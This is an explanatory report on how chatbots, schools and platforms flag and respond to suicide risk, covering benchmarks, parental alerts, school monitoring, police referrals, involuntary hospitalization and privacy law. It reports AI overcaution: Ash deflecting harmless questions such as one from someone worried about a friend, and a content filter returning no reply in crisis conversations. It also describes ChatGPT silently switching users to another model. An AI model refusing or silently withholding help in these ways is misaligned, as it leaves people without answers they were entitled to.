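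The survey also helps explain why people don't call. About a third of respondents had gone to a chatbot because they feared the people around them would judge them, and about a third had no professional or friend available at the time. One wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort". A helpline is open at night, but callers still have to talk to a stranger.

Of the 53 survey respondents, 42 were satisfied with what the chatbot did. This is weak evidence that chatbots help in a crisis, because the researchers recruited people who had chosen to use one, and anyone who came to serious harm afterwards was unlikely to fill in the survey. A more useful finding is that many respondents went on to do something constructive, such as talking to a friend. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should prepare people to contact another person, which takes more than giving them a phone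 number.

There is some evidence that a site can offer more than a number without being intrusive. The same paper describes an experiment on Tumblr, the blogging site, that showed a short self-help exercise to people whose searches contained words related to self-harm or suicide. The exercise reduced their self-hate. A keyword list is a crude way to find people in distress, but people flagged by mistake on Tumblr only saw an exercise they could skip.

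### Refusals, silence and a different model

A chatbot can also respond to risk by saying less. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* tested whether a model keeps talking to someone who discloses more and more. 43 therapists and trainees played invented clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client sent seven messages, each adding one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The therapists rated 829 replies.

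The model's replies nearly always expressed sympathy and told the client to seek support, but only 14 percent invited the client to say more, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5 percent in the first exchange and 0.8 percent in the seventh. Clinicians worry about this because a sudden loss of interest can feel like rejection to someone who has just confided. Asking someone about suicide does not plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

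The researchers call this withdrawal in response to risk, but the design can't separate risk from length. Every message added a risk factor, so the seventh message was always both the riskiest and the latest. A model that asks fewer questions as any conversation gets longer would produce the same result. Testing seven-message conversations about something like moving house would have separated the two effects. The model also became more likely to name the danger as the disclosures added up, so it did not withdraw in every sense. The study tested only one model, from 2025, which current chatbots have long since surpassed.

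Caution can also stop a chatbot from answering harmless questions. Before their audit of real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer. The GPT-5 models always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate, while Ash did so 5 percent of the time. In the next-lowest risk group, which included a question from someone worried that a friend was suicidal, Ash answered directly 27 percent of the time and the GPT-5 models about 90 percent.

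An indirect answer can still be helpful, and Ash isn't meant to provide statistics. Its caution also had a benefit, because Ash never directly answered the questions clinicians rated as high-risk, while GPT-5.1 answered 79 percent of them. But someone trying to help a suicidal friend needs an answer, and a chatbot that deflects the question treats the person asking as the one in danger.

The most extreme refusal is no reply. In tests by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, one model returned nothing in 7.5 percent of crisis conversations because of a content filter. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter blocked replies in 34 percent of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1 percent of those in which the user was planning suicide. A test that checked only whether the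 model had said anything harmful would count all of these missing replies as successes.

An operator can also leave the conversation open and change the model behind it. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would start sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that reasons for longer before it answers. Later that month, adults who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was moving them to another model, without telling them, whenever they talked about their feelings. OpenAI said the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the current model if asked.

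A more careful model could well be better for someone in danger, but for someone who was only sad, the switch changed the tone in the middle of a personal conversation and hinted that the software had classified them as unwell. The complaints show that some adults resented this, but people who didn't notice the change, or preferred the new replies, had no reason to post about it.

### Chatbots that do too little

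Most recent test results suggest the opposite problem, that chatbots recognize a crisis and then do too little about it. DistressBench contains 718 simulated conversations with users in distress, written by clinicians and crisis counselors. For each conversation, a clinician also listed what a good reply should contain, about ten items on average, and weighted each item. Three language models then judged the replies of 25 chatbot models against those lists. The judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

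The median model satisfied 71 percent of the weighted items, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88 percent. The table gives the results for six of the seven kinds of item. The best score in each row can come from a different model.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
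| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The seventh kind, safety disclaimers, had a median of 8.3 percent. It deserves less weight because a template put a disclaimer item into every list, so the item's presence is weak evidence of what clinicians consider important.

Models have learned what to avoid better than what to do. Even when a model satisfied every item about recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources 35.3 percent of the time. Rein and colleagues took a random sample of 200 conversations with such misses and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5 percent offered no route, so if the sample is representative, models that recognized a crisis gave no route to human help about 2 percent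 of the time. The remaining misses were mostly generic or incomplete guidance, such as a national number where the clinician wanted a specific service.

Models' replies scored about the same when the danger was greater, at 70 percent when the user was planning self-harm and 72 percent when the user was acting on it. The models did not respond with blanket refusals, which is an improvement on simpler safety systems.

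Some of the gap reflects a difference of opinion. When the researchers showed models their own reply beside one that included an item they had missed, without naming the item, the models usually preferred their own. They could pick out the compliant reply once they knew which item to look for. When the missing item was resources, the models defended leaving it out in their written reasons 39 percent of the time. They may be wrong, but the clinicians in earlier studies also disagreed about what a good reply looks like, and some people in distress do not want a list of phone numbers.

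Muse Spark 1.2 also benefited from length. Its typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a rough adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. A reply that long can satisfy many items and still be too much for a person in crisis to read.

DistressBench cannot show whether chatbots overreact, because all of its users are in distress. A model that sent every user to a crisis line, including those complaining about an exam, would not score lower for it. The conversations are also simulated, in English, and built around American services.

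Missed opportunities also remain common in other tests. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were still too willing to help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Refusing all such requests would prevent this, but it would also turn away a student writing a short story.

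The audit of Ash shows that a chatbot built for mental health can miss very little. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found only three in which someone raised self-injury and got no crisis contacts, and none in which this happened to someone who expressed suicidal thoughts. In one of the three, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the final message. The clinicians read only conversations that software had flagged first, so the true number may be higher, and most of the researchers worked for Ash's maker. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that chatbots inevitably fail people in crisis. Ash's users had chosen a mental-health service, where suicidal thoughts are easier to anticipate than in a chat about homework, and some of Ash's safety came from leaving questions unanswered, as described above.

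### Alerts to parents

An alert to a parent brings in someone who can sit with the child, lock away medicines and find a therapist. It also takes away the child's control over who knows. If the flag was wrong, the family may have a frightening evening and the child may trust the software or the parent less, though most families would probably get over that.

The danger is greater when home is part of the problem. Of the crises that Ajmani and colleagues collected, 40 percent began with a distressing event in a relationship, such as a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or a fight with family. One woman's only support was the boyfriend she was having trouble with. These were adults, and the researchers did not ask about abuse. But if teenagers' crises start in similar ways, an alert will sometimes reach the person the teenager was writing about. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert led to a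 student being outed to an unsupportive family.

A correct flag can harm a person as easily as a false one. A teenager who writes that she wants to die because her father hits her is at risk, and a call to her father could make things worse. A company's reviewer may see the abuse described in the conversation, but would need someone other than a parent to call.

An alert can also fail to arrive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and advertised parental notifications as one of its protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of these conversations triggered an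 alert. They received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but the testers could not see how the system works. OpenAI has people review cases before it alerts parents, and those reviewers may have judged the test messages less acute than the testers did, or recognized them as tests.

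Waiting for a pattern before alerting a parent would be a sensible way to cut false alarms, since a single joke about an exam on a new account would not trigger an alert. But it would be a poor rule for a teenager whose first message about suicide says she plans to kill herself tonight. An operator could avoid this problem by requiring a pattern only when a message is ambiguous. Waiting could also mislead parents who have linked an account, since they may reasonably take silence as a sign that their child is well.

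Teenagers who register as adults may get no alerts at all. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, but when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested adult-registered accounts over many days, none switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13. After the launch, ChatGPT also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted across mental-health conditions. The institute, which rated the product "Unacceptable Risk", gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it rates.

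Meta's policy of alerting parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous would produce the opposite mix of errors, with more families frightened by false alarms and fewer parents left unaware of a real risk. No controlled study appears to have tested whether either kind of alert reduces self-harm.

### Schools

In schools, a flagged student usually talks with a counselor. A good conversation can settle in a few minutes whether the student meant what they wrote, and can help a student who is struggling for some other reason. The student still has to leave class and explain private writing to an adult. At Dreyfoos School of the Arts in Florida, software called Lightspeed Alert flagged a threatening remark about a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted, and staff took the students out of class within minutes, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and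 even arrested*.

Asking students first can spare them this. Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, screens what students type and, when it detects a possible risk, says it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes what happens next. A student who says yes can specify that she is thinking of hurting herself or someone else, is worried about someone hurting her, or is concerned that another person needs help. For a severe risk, the chatbot asks standard questions about severity, gives a hotline number and helps the student write a safety plan, while an automatic message goes to school staff. If the student says no, one of Alongside's clinical staff reviews the chat within 24 hours.

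Asking the student first would clear up the exam complaint without involving a teacher, and it would let a student who is worried about a friend say so. It would also let a student report danger at home before anyone calls home. But some students in danger will say no, and then a day may pass before anyone reads the chat. A student who knows that "yes" sends a message to the school has a reason to say no. The study followed students over time without a comparison group, so it can't show how many did.

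Forceful responses are common enough in some districts to matter. WUSF reports that in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. That is about one examination for every seven alerts, or about 18 a year. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require an examination when a person appears to be a danger to themselves or others.

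That share is hard to judge without knowing what the examiners found. If most of the 72 students were close to killing themselves, the alerts did a lot of good, and the district showed restraint by not ordering examinations in the other six out of seven cases. If most had made a remark like the exam complaint, the district detained dozens of children needlessly. The total also includes any alerts about violence or bullying, so the share of suicide alerts that led to an examination could be higher than one in seven.

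Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group, says many children remember an involuntary examination as "a really traumatic and damaging experience". Boyd is an advocate, and WUSF gives no figures for this claim. Some children who needed the examination will remember it that way too, so bad memories alone don't prove that a hold was a mistake. But an unnecessary examination does far more harm than a visit to the counselor, so a school needs much stronger evidence of danger before starting an examination.

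### Police

A mistaken flag can lead to arrest, as it did for a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in August 2023. She and her friends were joking in a chat that the school monitored, including about people calling her Mexican because she had a tan. When someone asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the school day ended. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a detention facility overnight, and her parents could not see her until the next day. A court sentenced her to eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

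The software was looking for threats, so the case does not show how well it detects suicide risk. The case still matters for distressed students, because the same company's software scans their writing and sends alerts to the same school officials. The girl's mother, Lesley Mathis, blames technology that picks up words without regard to context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blames how the school used the alert, and said he wished it had been "a teachable moment". Both can be right, because the software flagged a joke and then school officials and officers treated the alert as proof, although the officials could have read the rest of the chat and the officers could have asked the girl about it.

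Police usually respond to a suicide flag with a welfare check. If someone has taken an overdose and is alone, officers who break down the door may save her life, which an on-screen message could not do. Meta's 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year probably include some cases like this.

A wrong flag can send armed officers to the home of someone who isn't expecting them. Most visits presumably end with an embarrassed conversation at the door, but a few have ended in death. In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a check on her well-being. No software was involved, but her death shows that the visit itself carries a risk, which software would impose on more people if it sent police out more often. People in a real crisis face that risk too, and may be more likely to hold a weapon or react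 badly to police.

There are no good figures on how often this happens after a school flag. According to an essay in TIME that draws on research by the think tank RAND, nobody documents how schools and police respond to alerts, or whether a flagged student gets care or has a violent encounter with an officer.

A welfare check can also lead to the hospital. In Pennsylvania, a relative who wants someone examined against their will must persuade a government official that the case is serious enough, but a police officer can start the process without that approval. Officers started 22.5 percent of the cases in the best study of what happens to people afterward.

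### Involuntary hospitalization

American doctors hospitalize people against their will about 1.2 million times a year, aiming to keep them safe until the worst has passed and to begin treatment. It is hard to establish whether this works, because doctors try to hospitalize the people in most danger. If those patients later die more often than the ones sent home, the hospital may have harmed them, or they may just have been more ill. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* explains that randomized trials are difficult in this field, so researchers have relied mostly on observational comparisons.

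Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found a way around this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a person arrives for an involuntary examination, the next free emergency doctor usually takes the case, so which doctor a patient gets is close to random. Doctors differ in how readily they hospitalize. Those near the low end of the range hospitalized 64 percent of the people they examined, and those near the high end hospitalized 93 percent.

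The economists compared patients who came to the same hospital at similar times but saw doctors who differed in how readily they hospitalized people. Patients of the stricter doctors should be no more ill on average, so any difference in later outcomes should come from the extra hospitalizations. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in hospitalization rates gives the effect per hospitalization. For example, suppose the stricter doctors hospitalize 29 percentage points more of their patients, and 0.29 percentage points more of their patients die. Then hospitalization raises the risk of death by 0.29 / 0.29, or 1 percentage point, for patients whose hospitalization depended on which doctor they saw.

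Judgment-call patients are those whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would send home. They accounted for about 43 percent of the 16,630 first-time examinations in the study, from 2014 to 2023. The method can't measure the effect of hospitalization on patients whom every doctor would hospitalize. The table gives the estimated outcomes for 1,000 judgment-call patients in the three months after the examination.

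| Outcome within three months | Sent home | Hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 11 | 21 |
| Charged with a violent crime | 33 | 59 |

Hospitalization nearly doubled both risks. The team looked for explanations and found that patients' employment and earnings fell after a hospital stay, and that more of them went to homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year. More than half of the people examined had held a job in the year before, and people can lose a job after a sudden absence of several days. Hospitalization made no meaningful difference to whether patients later used outpatient care or took their medication, so there was little sign that holds connected this group with treatment.

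In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer objects that the hospitalized patients were more severely ill, that the method's assumptions are false and that deaths were too rare for a sample of that size. The first objection would defeat a simple comparison of hospitalized and released patients, but the New York Fed study compares patients by the doctor they happened to see. Emanuel and colleagues checked whether doctors who hospitalized more often got patients who differed in age, race, past arrests and similar traits, and found no significant pattern. Their patients could still differ in severity that the records don't capture, though it is not obvious why that would vary with how often a doctor hospitalizes.

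The point about rare deaths is stronger. The table's rates imply between 80 and 150 deaths among the roughly 7,000 judgment-call patients. A difference of one percentage point is large relative to that baseline, but its exact size is uncertain. The method also assumes that the examining doctor affects the patient only through the decision to hospitalize. Nobody can prove that, though it helps that a different team treats patients on the ward. deBoer is right that one county's results should not decide national policy, and the paper is preliminary. It is still better evidence than the usual comparison, and it puts the burden of proof on those who assume that holding a borderline patient is the safe choice.

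The results apply most directly to adults whose posts or chats lead to a police visit and then an examination. A message that might be a joke is likely to produce a borderline case, unless the doctor can rule out danger at once. But half the people in the study had reportedly attempted suicide, and all of them had worried someone, such as a relative or police officer, who had usually seen them in person. People flagged by software may be less ill, in which case there would be less harm for a hold to prevent.

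The study can't be applied directly to the students in Polk County. It excluded everyone under 18 because parents take part in decisions about children. Children have no jobs to lose, which removes one likely cause of harm, but they may find the experience more frightening. Similar estimates for children would be valuable, since flags from school software lead to children undergoing these examinations.

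Allegheny County's figures suggest that hospitals are an unreliable check on earlier mistakes. Officials approved 84 percent of requests for an examination, and doctors then hospitalized 78 percent of the people examined. Of the 424 doctors, 46 hospitalized everyone they saw. Fewer than half the cases went to the main psychiatric hospital, where a psychiatrist does the examination. Elsewhere, a patient could be admitted without a formal psychiatric opinion. Many of these decisions were surely correct. But hospital administrators told the researchers that doctors feel pressure from the community to hospitalize, and a doctor who sends home someone who then dies faces far worse consequences than one who holds someone unnecessarily.

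### Whether responding to flags prevents suicide

Schools have used monitoring software for years without a good test of whether it saves lives. Both sides of the debate often cite RAND's report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). The researchers interviewed parents, advocates and school staff, and concluded that the software could be one useful way for schools to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive. They also found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Interviews can show what people value and fear about the software, but not whether it prevents deaths, and the New West Record reports that no independent study has shown a measurable fall in student suicide rates.

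The report's co-author Benjamin Boudreaux points out that more alerts won't improve prevention if a school has too few counselors to act on them. This is common, since RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes staff shortages as one reason schools bought the software. Students who need help could be flagged and still have no counselor to see.

School officials' accounts of saved lives deserve some weight. A counselor who finds a student with a plan and the means to carry it out has good reason to believe that the alert mattered. But most people who have suicidal thoughts do not kill themselves, and a friend or teacher might have noticed some of these students anyway. Counting each case as a life saved therefore overstates the benefit of the alerts, and it leaves out students who became less willing to seek help because of a mistaken alert.

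A trial could settle much of this, and it is more feasible than the rarity of suicide suggests. Suppose one student in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, the general-population rate that Spittal and colleagues used. Detecting a one-fifth reduction by the usual statistical standards would take about 350 deaths in the comparison group, which means following about 3.5 million students for a year with the software and as many without it. Gaggle alone monitors 5.8 million. A real trial would need more students than this, because younger children have lower suicide rates and districts differ from one another. Suicide attempts and hospital visits for self-harm are much more common, so a trial that counted those would need far fewer students. Districts that want the software could adopt it in random order over several years, with the later ones serving as the comparison.

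There is more evidence about what happens when a trained person responds to a flag immediately, though it does not come from a controlled test. Supportiv runs anonymous group chats in which a moderator helps people with similar troubles support one another. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), by current and former Supportiv employees, covers 169,181 chats from 2024. Software flagged possible suicidal thoughts, and a moderator followed up an average of 71 seconds later by asking directly whether the person wanted to kill themselves right now. Anyone who said yes, or could not confirm that they were safe, was referred to a screen of one-click crisis contacts. Moderators made 5,472 such referrals.

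This is a good way to handle false positives, because a person who was exaggerating can say so within a minute or two and go back to the chat. The moderator is already there, so a flag doesn't bring in a stranger or inform the family. Supportiv keeps no names, so it can't find out how many of the 5,472 then contacted a crisis service.

The study also reports that users' language became less depressed, by up to 29 percent, and more optimistic over the course of a chat. This evidence is much weaker. Every group in the comparison had used the service, so none shows what would have happened without it. The analysis included only chats in which one of the first three messages showed strong negative emotion, and people selected at a low moment tend to look better soon afterwards anyway. A language model scored the emotions from the text. The study also excluded users with active suicidal thoughts,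 because a referral changed the course of their chats, so the mood results do not cover the people at greatest risk.

The best-supported response is direct help with suicidal thoughts, followed by further contact. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* cites a review of nearly 50 years of randomized trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. The safety plan with follow-up phone calls that Ross and colleagues costed is one of the cheaper forms of this help, but the evidence for it comes mainly from emergency patients.

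A student or chatbot user flagged by software may not know that anyone is watching and may not want a follow-up call. The call could have a smaller effect for that reason, or because many of the people called would never have been in danger. A school could test whether the calls help by offering them to a random half of the students whose alerts a counselor considers serious but not urgent, and giving the other half the usual care. This would not withhold help from anyone in immediate danger.

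## What flagging does to privacy and to what people will write

A flagging system has to scan everyone to find the few people at risk, so even people it never flags lose some privacy. In the earlier example of a million users, the system correctly flagged 1,350, or about one in every 740 people it scanned. Almost 99% of users never set off a flag.

Users lose some privacy even when software scans their words and no person reads them. A student who knows that her school uses Gaggle can't tell in advance which sentences a reviewer will see, so she has to treat every sentence as one that somebody might read. Spam filters also scan everyone's email, and few people object, but a spam filter doesn't report the writer to a school or a parent.

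The loss for each unflagged person is probably small, but people often have no say in it. Parents told reporters that their children's schools either had not disclosed the software or had buried the disclosure in long technology forms, according to a summary of the Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation in Newsday. Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers, unsuccessfully asked their school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, to let them opt out of Gaggle. Supporters of monitoring argue that a school computer is the wrong place for private self-exploration. That is a fair point about a laptop in a classroom, but it is less convincing for a student's own device at home, which Gaggle also covers while the student is logged into a school account.

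Some of the people affected never used the service. A student who writes "My friend says she's going to kill herself tonight" puts information about the friend's mental health into the school's files.

### What operators keep and who sees it

A flag usually turns a passing remark into a stored record. Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever set off the alert. The company's reviewers see it first, then the school's emergency contacts, often on their phones late at night. A counselor, a parent or a police officer may see it after that, though the student may have been writing for one teacher or for nobody.

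Such a record can embarrass a student long after it has stopped being useful. A screenshot suggesting that a student is in danger tonight is vital for a few hours and may help a counselor for a few months. Ten years later it helps nobody, but the student still wouldn't want a stranger to read it.

Operators have one good reason to keep old flags, even false ones, which is to train software not to flag harmless posts, such as jokes about homework. Facebook's classifier became useful only after engineers trained it on posts that reviewers had cleared. A company could remove names from the posts it keeps, but a detailed account of a family crisis can identify its writer without a name.

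### A health condition the writer never disclosed

A flag creates new information. A student who writes "this exam makes me want to die" has told her school that she dislikes an exam, and the flag adds the suggestion that she may be suicidal. A counselor who sees the sentence can reassess that suggestion, but someone who sees only an entry in a file or a count of past alerts has no way to do so.

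Mental illness used to have some natural privacy, because clinicians could assess people's thoughts and feelings only if those people agreed to talk about them. Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* that software can now bypass that protection. They describe a study in which 223 people, some healthy and some with schizophrenia-type or mood disorders, shared 3.4 million Facebook messages and 142,390 images. An algorithm could distinguish the groups, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77, using posts made more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalization.

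At that accuracy, most flags on ordinary users would be false positives, because few such users have these disorders. The accuracy is still high enough to tempt a company to try, and someone the company labeled might not suspect any illness. Medical ethics gives patients the right to know their diagnosis and the option of not hearing it, but someone whose posts a company scans without asking gets neither.

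Loch and colleagues compare this with a doctor who spotted a cancerous blemish on a football commentator's face while watching television and emailed the BBC. The commentator had treatment and later thanked the doctor on air. Few people would be as grateful for an email saying they seemed to be developing schizophrenia, because mental illness carries a stigma that skin cancer doesn't. A mistake also does more lasting harm. Even among people who meet the clinical criteria for a high risk of psychosis, 76 percent never develop a psychotic disorder, and all of them could suffer from the label.

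### Leaks and resale

The clearest privacy failure happened while reporters were investigating Gaggle. They asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records showing what kind of content the software flagged. Officials sent links to Gaggle's screenshots without realizing that anyone with a link could open them. The links gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which Gaggle had stored without a password or firewall. In some, students described suicide attempts.

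Gaggle then changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged into a Gaggle account can open a screenshot, a change the company said it had already been working on. The links work without a login for the first 72 hours so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night, and having to find a password could indeed delay a counselor while a student is in danger. But the time limit only restricts who can open the screenshots and doesn't delete them.

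Every document in that release was there because of a flag. A student whose story or song lyric Gaggle had flagged by mistake therefore faced the same exposure as a student in crisis, and anyone who read the file might have confused the two.

Organizations can also share mental-health data on purpose. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, lets people in distress text with a volunteer. In January 2022, Politico reported that the nonprofit had been giving data from those conversations to Loris, a for-profit spin-off that, according to Silicon Republic, develops AI for customer service teams. Crisis Text Line also owned part of Loris.

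Crisis Text Line replied that it had anonymized the data. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, objected that the arrangement still made money from people's most vulnerable moments, however well the data was anonymized. This criticism was awkward to answer because EPIC had called Crisis Text Line a "model steward of personal data" in 2018, based on a discussion about sharing data with academics in which nobody had mentioned Loris. EPIC also quoted the nonprofit's own website from 2016, which had called commercial use of the data "gross" and promised that it would happen "never ever ever".

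Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The organization said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. It had also added a plainer summary at the top of its terms, a tacit admission that someone texting in a crisis might not have understood what they were agreeing to.

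The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, charged that the online counseling service BetterHelp had promised to keep health data private, then shared customers' email addresses, internet addresses and answers to a health questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. Even an email address is sensitive here because it can identify someone who has looked for counseling.

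The final order of July 2023 required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million toward partial refunds and barred it from sharing health data for advertising, according to the FTC. BetterHelp also had to tell the firms that received the data to delete it, and had to limit how long it kept such data. When the FTC proposed the order, it said this would be the first time it had returned money to people whose health data a company had compromised.

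People chose to use BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line, but flagging systems collect equally intimate material from people who haven't asked for help. The operators of these systems face some of the same temptations.

### Samaritans Radar

The best-documented public backlash against flagging unfolded over nine days. On October 29, 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free Twitter plug-in. It emailed subscribers when someone they followed posted words from a list associated with distress. The email linked to the tweet and asked whether the subscriber was worried. Subscribers who said yes were directed to advice on how to help.

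Subscribers had agreed to this, but the people whose tweets Radar scanned had neither agreed nor been told. Many critics were people with mental-health problems who supported one another on Twitter, often using the phrases that Radar looked for. They feared that others would censor their own tweets, and that bullies could sign up to learn when a victim was struggling, as Samaritans now acknowledges. Some said the app made them feel more vulnerable, according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. The charity suspended Radar on November 7, apologized a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It deleted all the data.

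Samaritans had told users that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public, and maintained that it was not legally responsible for the data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, rejected both arguments in a letter dated December 19, 2014, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full.

The regulator's reasoning applies to much of the flagging that came later. Radar stored Twitter IDs, every tweet it tagged and a count of the flags against each person, so it was processing personal data. Samaritans was responsible for the processing because it had decided how and why to do it. Since the stated aim was to find suicidal people, some of the flagged tweets very probably contained health information, which the law protected more strictly. The tweets being public did not settle the matter, because an email from a respected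 suicide-prevention charity changes how a reader sees a tweet, especially when the writer was never in distress. The regulator also thought few people would expect their tweets to trigger such an email.

The letter also cites media reports that only 4 percent of the alerts were genuine. It doesn't explain how anyone judged them, so the figure is only a rough guide. The regulator doubted that a system with such a low success rate could be fair. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. It knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered harm in the short time Radar ran.

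Samaritans spent a year on the app, with help from leading academics in linguistics, and tested it on a large number of people. Most of the testers had some connection to the project, though, and many wanted it to succeed. A better word list would have reduced false alarms, but it would not have answered the main objection, which came from people who had not been consulted.

### The law in the United States

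In the United States, HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, protects a patient who tells her clinician at the online provider Cerebral that she wants to die, but not if she types the same sentence into an ordinary ChatGPT account. HIPAA applies to health-care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and their contractors. It doesn't protect health information held by anyone else, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* explains. Schools come under a separate federal law on student records.

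For most platforms and chatbot companies, that leaves the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, a federal rule on notifying people of health-data breaches, and state laws that HIPAA Journal calls patchy. The FTC's power works best against a company that breaks its promises. BetterHelp and GoodRx had both promised privacy. GoodRx, a prescription-discount service, paid $1.5 million in 2023 for sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google. It is harder to accuse a chatbot company of deception if its privacy policy says that it may pass chats to the police.

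A bill to close this gap, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, is not yet law. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced it in November 2025, and the Senate health committee passed it by 22 votes to 0 on July 30, 2026. It would cover any identifiable data relating to a person's health, whoever holds it, and that definition looks broad enough to include a suicide-risk flag. People could see the data a company held about them, correct it and have it deleted within 30 days. Companies would need written permission to sell it.

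Under one provision of the bill, a company could not give people's health data to the government without something like a court warrant or a subpoena. Unless Congress or the agencies made an exception for emergencies, that might prevent a chatbot company from sending a suicidal user's messages to the police.

The bill leaves most of the rules to the FTC and the health department, which would have 18 months to write them. Even if it became law at the end of 2026, there might be no working rules until mid-2028. People could not sue over violations. Gary Hsuanyu Liu, who wrote the Petrie-Flom Center's analysis, expects the agencies to write narrow rules because they will anticipate legal challenges. A federal judge in Texas struck down the health department's last attempt to extend health privacy, a 2024 rule on reproductive health records, about a year after the department issued it.

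### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whoever holds it. Organizations may use this "special category" of data only on limited grounds, such as a person's explicit consent. The protection extends to sensitive information that software infers, which was one of the Irish regulator's concerns when Facebook wanted to bring its suicide-prevention tool to the EU.

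In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to these rules, after dropping a draft change to the treatment of sensitive data. Anu Talus, who chairs the umbrella group of European data-protection authorities, was "quite relieved" that the change was dropped (Newman, 2025). The proposal still contained new exceptions for AI, including one that would let sensitive data remain in an AI system when removing it would take disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, argues that this would weaken protection for both stated and inferred information.

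The change would matter for flagging because people's messages are training data. A company that trained a classifier on posts about suicide might be able to argue that removing those posts afterwards was too much work.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The existing protection for inferred health data remains in force until they agree on a text with the European Parliament.

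In the EU, strict limits on Facebook's software kept people who wrote worrying posts from being labelled, but also removed the chance that they would get support.

### Whether people hold back

Someone who fears being labelled, having their writing leaked or getting a police visit may not write at all, which leaves the software nothing to detect. This chilling effect is also one of the hardest harms to measure.

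Most cases in this debate record what people fear. Radar's critics worried that Twitter users would censor themselves, but Samaritans suspended the app before anyone could have measured whether they tweeted less. In Durham, North Carolina, a student reported to the school district losing trust in teachers during a trial of Gaggle. The school board stopped using the software to avoid eroding students' relationships with adults. That was a reasonable response to the risk, but it doesn't show how many students had stopped confiding in anyone.

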